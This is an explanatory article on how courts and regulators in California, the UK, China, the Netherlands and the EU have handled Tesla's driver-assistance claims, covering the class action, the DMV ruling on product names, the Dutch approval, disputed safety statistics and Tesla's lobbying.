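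Recovering $8,000 would not pay for years of litigation against Tesla, so the case depends on combining thousands of buyers into a class. To do that, LoSavio had to show that the important questions had the same answer for every buyer, including whether they had seen Tesla's claim.

In August 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California certified the classes in *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation*. She found that the hardware claim had been on the Autopilot page of Tesla's website from October 2016 to August 2024. Tesla doesn't buy television advertisements or sell through independent dealers. Its website was the main source of information about FSD, and often the only written one, so she thought it reasonable to infer that almost everyone who spent thousands of dollars on the software had read it.

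LoSavio could not show that the cross-country promise had reached enough people to meet this test. Musk had made it at a press conference and in a few Twitter posts, two of which drew about 2,000 and 300 reactions, and Judge Lin would not infer that most buyers had seen it. The only dated promise in the case therefore dropped out of the class claims more than a year before the appeal.

The classes were already narrow, covering only Californians who paid for FSD between October 2016 and July 2024. Anyone who bought after 19 May 2017 also had to have opted out of Tesla's arbitration agreement, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Few people opt out of such agreements, so most FSD buyers were never going to benefit from this case.

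On 16 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out the class certification in LoSavio's lawsuit against Tesla. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026), the judges held that there were too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before paying. They did not decide whether Tesla's hardware claim was false. The lawsuit continues, but without the other buyers.

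Both courts had a point. A claim printed on a product's box reaches every buyer, whereas an FSD buyer could complete an order without opening the Autopilot page. Suppose 90% of 10,000 buyers had read that page. The other 1,000 would have no claim based on it, and a court could identify them only by questioning each buyer about a web page they might have looked at nine years ago. But Judge Lin's inference is plausible, because few people would spend thousands of dollars on software without reading what the seller says it does.

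The buyers' lawyers said the appeal judges "did not fully appreciate the unique circumstances" of Tesla's marketing. They have since asked the full Ninth Circuit to clarify the standard for class actions over deceptive advertising, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

The case stopped being a class action just as the evidence for the underlying claim was getting stronger. In 2024, before his April 2026 admission about Hardware 3, Musk said Tesla would have to upgrade that computer for owners who had bought FSD. Tesla had told buyers that FSD depended on regulatory approval, but LoSavio produced evidence that the company had never applied to deploy a Level 3 or higher car in California, which makes it hard to blame regulators there for the wait.

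### California's case over two names

The California DMV, which licenses the companies that make and sell cars in the state, didn't have to identify a misled buyer. The vehicle code forbids those companies to advertise with statements they know, or would know if they took reasonable care, are untrue or misleading. A separate state law, in force since 2023, forbids names and marketing that would lead a reasonable person to think a driver-assistance feature makes the car autonomous.

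The DMV first accused Tesla in July 2022. In November 2023, according to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*, it filed the accusations that led to the ruling. It objected to "Autopilot" and to "Full Self-Driving Capability", Tesla's name for the FSD package at the time. An administrative law judge, who hears disputes between state agencies and the businesses they license, held a five-day hearing in 2025.

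Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016. Electrek (2026) called this defence brazen and compared it to a statute of limitations on misleading the public. The defence does little to show that the names misled no one, but it is fair to ask why the DMV let Tesla use "Full Self-Driving" for almost six years before first objecting formally.

The judge sided with the DMV. She wrote that the name "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of deliberately using ambiguity to mislead consumers, and she proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California.

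On 16 December 2025 the California DMV adopted her finding that both names broke state law, but gave Tesla 60 days to correct its marketing before any penalty took effect. It permanently set aside the manufacturing suspension. The threat to Tesla's sales licence was still serious. The Star's *Tesla avoids suspension by California regulator after corrective marketing changes* (2026) notes that demand for electric cars had plunged after US tax credits expired.

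Tesla discontinued Autopilot as a product in January 2026. On 17 February, the California DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using the word "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must monitor the system.

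The case took more than three years from accusation to ruling. It changed what Tesla could call its software, but it didn't give any buyer a refund or restrict Musk's forecasts. The forecasts and the name were connected, because "Full Self-Driving" would have been an accurate description if Tesla had met its December 2017 date. While the technology was delayed, customers kept buying a product whose name described something that did not exist.

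### Marketing rules in other countries

Other governments have also concluded that words such as "self-driving" need policing, and some have gone further than California.

| Place | What it restricts | How it enforces the rule |
|---|---|---|
| California | Names and advertising that would make a reasonable person think driver assistance is autonomous | The DMV can suspend a company's licence to make or sell cars |
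| United Kingdom | Listed terms, for any vehicle the government has not authorised as self-driving; marketing likely to confuse people about whether a car can drive itself | Criminal offences under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 |
| China | Exaggerated claims and terms such as "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver assistance | The industry ministry instructs carmakers directly and controls approval of their models |

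The British approach is the most precise. Ministers list protected terms, which companies may use in marketing only for vehicles that have passed a government test of whether they can drive safely without a person monitoring them. Companies therefore don't have to guess what a reasonable person would think "self-driving" means. But they could easily avoid the listed terms by using other words, so the Act adds a broader offence of confusing consumers. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the whole Act into effect from the second half of 2027.

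China acted after a crash in March 2025, when a Xiaomi SU7 that had been using driver assistance hit a highway barrier and three people died. The next month the industry ministry called in about 60 representatives of the car industry and told them to stop exaggerating what such systems could do, to describe them as assisted driving, and to state their limits. It also told them not to test unfinished software on their customers, which would have ruled out Tesla's FSD beta. Tesla had already dropped "FSD" from the product's Chinese name in March.

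These rules deal mainly with what a car can do now, so an executive who tells investors that cars will drive themselves next year doesn't obviously break any of them. The British offence of confusing consumers comes closest to covering such promises. A buyer who hears "it will drive itself by December" in a showroom could conclude that the car nearly can already, but a prosecutor would have to show that the statement was likely to confuse people about the car's present abilities.

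### The Dutch approval

In Europe, Tesla needed permission before it could offer FSD (Supervised). A carmaker there has to obtain type approval, in which one country's authority certifies that a model meets the rules and the others accept the certificate. Parts of FSD didn't fit the existing rules, so Tesla applied under an exemption for new technology. The applicant has to prove with test results that the system is at least as safe as the rules require. One country can then approve it provisionally for its own roads, and others can choose to accept that approval. Approval for the whole EU needs votes in favour from at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

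Tesla sought approval from RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, and announced in November 2025 that the agency had committed to granting it in February 2026. Tesla also encouraged supporters to thank RDW. The agency replied on its website that the two were working towards a decision in February, but that it was not yet certain they would meet that date. It asked people to stop contacting it because the messages took up staff time and would not affect the schedule.

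In effect, RDW had agreed to a target, and Tesla had announced it as a commitment by the agency that was supposed to judge Tesla. If RDW needed more time, it would appear to be breaking a promise.

RDW took the time anyway and approved the system in April. Dutch drivers could use it from 10 April, about six weeks after the end of February. They may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road and remain responsible. According to NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026), RDW had spent about 18 months testing and evaluating the system and concluded that it could improve road safety if people used it correctly.

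### Tesla's safety figures

In June 2026 Reuters reported on letters and presentations that Tesla had given to regulators in the Netherlands and Sweden. Tesla's first letter to the Dutch regulator RDW, in November 2024, linked to the company's own safety report. Tesla and its executives have claimed that Full Self-Driving (FSD) is up to ten times safer than a human driver, but independent researchers told Reuters that the comparisons behind this claim were invalid.

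Tesla compared crashes in which its own cars' airbags deployed with US statistics that include milder crashes. According to the crash rates Waymo publishes for human drivers, injury crashes are 2.3 times as common as airbag crashes. A company whose cars were exactly as safe as human drivers could therefore make them look more than twice as safe by comparing its airbag crashes with everyone else's injury crashes.

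Tesla compared its cars with the average American car, which is much older and lacks newer safety features. On one slide, it claimed that cars using FSD travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average US driver. According to Stan (2026), in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*, researchers objected to an assumption behind this claim, that FSD-equipped Teslas would replace every vehicle on US roads and that each would be at least seven times safer than the one it replaced. This assumption takes for granted the safety advantage that Tesla was trying to show.

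The Dutch regulator RDW rejected the suggestion that Tesla had misled it. According to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026), RDW said it had used some of Tesla's data but had also run its own tests. It considered Tesla's system at least as safe as comparable ones from BMW and Ford, which already let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. It added that about 40,000 Teslas had driven some 24 million kilometres on Dutch roads with the system without significant incidents.

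The independent tests are a good answer, since RDW could have reached the same decision without Tesla's statistics. The road record of 24 million kilometres (about 15 million miles) adds less than it seems to, because at the 2025 US death rate, ordinary drivers would have an 85% chance of covering that distance without a death. Drivers were also supervising the system, so they deserve some of the credit.

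### Tesla's pressure on officials

In October Reuters published a longer investigation, carried by Claims Journal as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). It draws on hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and regulators in seven countries. During the Dutch review, Tesla repeatedly tried to make the examination less intensive and pushed, with some success, to set the testing methods. Staff at the Dutch agency, RDW, often sent conciliatory replies that mentioned "shared" or "mutual" objectives. Five experts on self-driving regulation read the exchanges and had concerns about the agency's impartiality.

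RDW replied that it assesses every manufacturer's systems objectively and that working with manufacturers is routine. This is true but incomplete. An agency can't test a car's software without the company's help, and polite emails are only weak evidence that the examination was lax. Tesla's influence over the test methods is more worrying, because a company that helps choose the tests can steer them away from what its cars do badly. The emails would be easier to interpret alongside RDW's correspondence with BMW or Ford, which might be just as friendly.

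After the Dutch approval, Tesla sent regulators across Europe new safety studies. These compared cars driven by its own professional drivers using FSD with cars that ordinary owners drove themselves. The FSD cars had covered only tens or hundreds of thousands of miles, far too few to compare crash rates. Tesla instead counted events it treated as signs of danger, including hard braking, sharp cornering, honking and infrequent use of the indicators.

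Seven traffic-safety researchers reviewed the studies for Reuters. They considered hard braking a reasonable but imperfect proxy for danger, and honking a poor one. Trained drivers who know the software well are likely to have fewer close calls than ordinary owners. All seven said the studies provided no evidence for the main claim of Tesla's campaign, that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

Tesla distributed these studies only after RDW had decided, so they can't explain the Dutch approval. They could have influenced the countries that followed, but those countries were relying heavily on the Dutch research, which makes an error in it more likely to go unnoticed. If each agency's review has a 10% chance of missing a serious fault, three independent reviews would all miss it only once in 1,000 times. If two of the three agencies simply accept the first one's work, the chance is still one in ten.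 The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, made a similar objection in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), which criticised the prospect of approving hands-off driving across the EU based on a single national decision.

### Changes before the EU vote

By early October, seven other EU countries had accepted the Dutch approval, and by late November close to a dozen had. Tesla made two visible concessions in the meantime. It renamed the product "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after German objections to the name "Full Self-Driving", and it agreed to let the cars speed less.

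RDW announced on 3 November that it had approved a set of changes Tesla had requested. According to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026), the most important one reduces how far the software may exceed the speed limit. On a street with a limit of 50 km/h, the maximum falls from 75 km/h to 55. A car at 75 km/h has 86% more kinetic energy than one at 55, so being hit at the lower speed is much less dangerous. The new cap works only if the software identifies the speed limit correctly, and in September a Belgian safety group had found that it often misread the signs.

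The EU's Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, where member countries vote, had discussed the application at two meetings without deciding. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next meeting moved from 1 December to 7 December and then to 15 December, without explanation. A European Commission spokesperson confirmed the last date in The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). The draft agenda mentions a possible vote for the first time, though ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, still said only that one might take place at that meeting.

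Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reported on 4 December that France has said it will vote in favour of authorising the system. France has about 15% of the EU's population, so its vote carries much more weight than those of most countries that have approved the system so far. But according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before it can receive EU-wide approval.

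### Closer scrutiny or successful pressure?

Overpromising may lead regulators to examine a company more closely because they have learned to distrust its claims. Or it may make them less willing to restrict the company, because one that has convinced millions of people that its software saves lives can make a cautious agency look like an obstacle.

It helps to separate the decisions that turned on what a company had said from those that turned on how its cars drove.

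| Decision | Role of the company's claims | Role of driving or test data |
|---|---|---|
| FSD beta recall, February 2023 | None apparent | Central: how the cars behaved at junctions and speed-limit changes |
| Cruise suspension, October 2023 | Central: it left the dragging out of its account | Central: the car moved with a woman underneath it |
| Investor suit, 2024 and 2025 | Central, but the investors could not show that they were dishonest | Slight |
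| DMV ruling, December 2025 | Central: two product names | Slight: the system needed a driver |
| Dutch approval, April 2026 | Tesla supplied its own safety statistics | Central, by RDW's account: its own tests as well as Tesla's data |
| Buyers' class action, October 2026 | Central: who had seen the hardware claim | None |

None of the authorities punished a company for being late. In the two court cases, judges considered promises about timing and granted the plaintiffs no relief for them. The regulators that acted on a company's words did so over a product name or an account of a crash, which officials can check against the facts without waiting for a deadline to pass.

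There is some evidence that Musk's forecasts attracted scrutiny. The California DMV questioned Tesla's staff about them in 2021 and later brought the case over Tesla's product names. But the names broke state law regardless of his predictions, and a company with the same advertising and a modest chief executive should have lost too. European regulators had an obvious reason to be wary of Tesla, but the changes they obtained concerned the product's name and how the software drives, and a less controversial company might have had to make them too.

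The evidence of pressure is more direct, because Reuters found it in Tesla's own emails, but it is much stronger on what Tesla tried than on what the company achieved. The campaign around the February date didn't secure approval by then. Tesla gained some influence over the tests, but nobody has shown that RDW would have refused the system if it had designed every test alone.

The original speed margin is the most uncomfortable detail for RDW. In April it approved software that could exceed the speed limit by half, and seven months later it approved a much lower margin. A critic could reasonably ask why it didn't insist on the lower margin from the start. RDW could answer that ordinary cruise control lets a driver set any speed, and that the driver is responsible in both cases. But setting cruise control to 75 in a 50 zone is a deliberate choice, and a driver who trusts the software may speed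 without noticing.

Pressure and scrutiny can also affect different stages of the same application. Tesla needed only one willing agency to get started and could concentrate its efforts there. EU-wide approval requires support from governments that have less to gain from defending the Dutch decision. The speed limit and the name changed after the application reached those governments.
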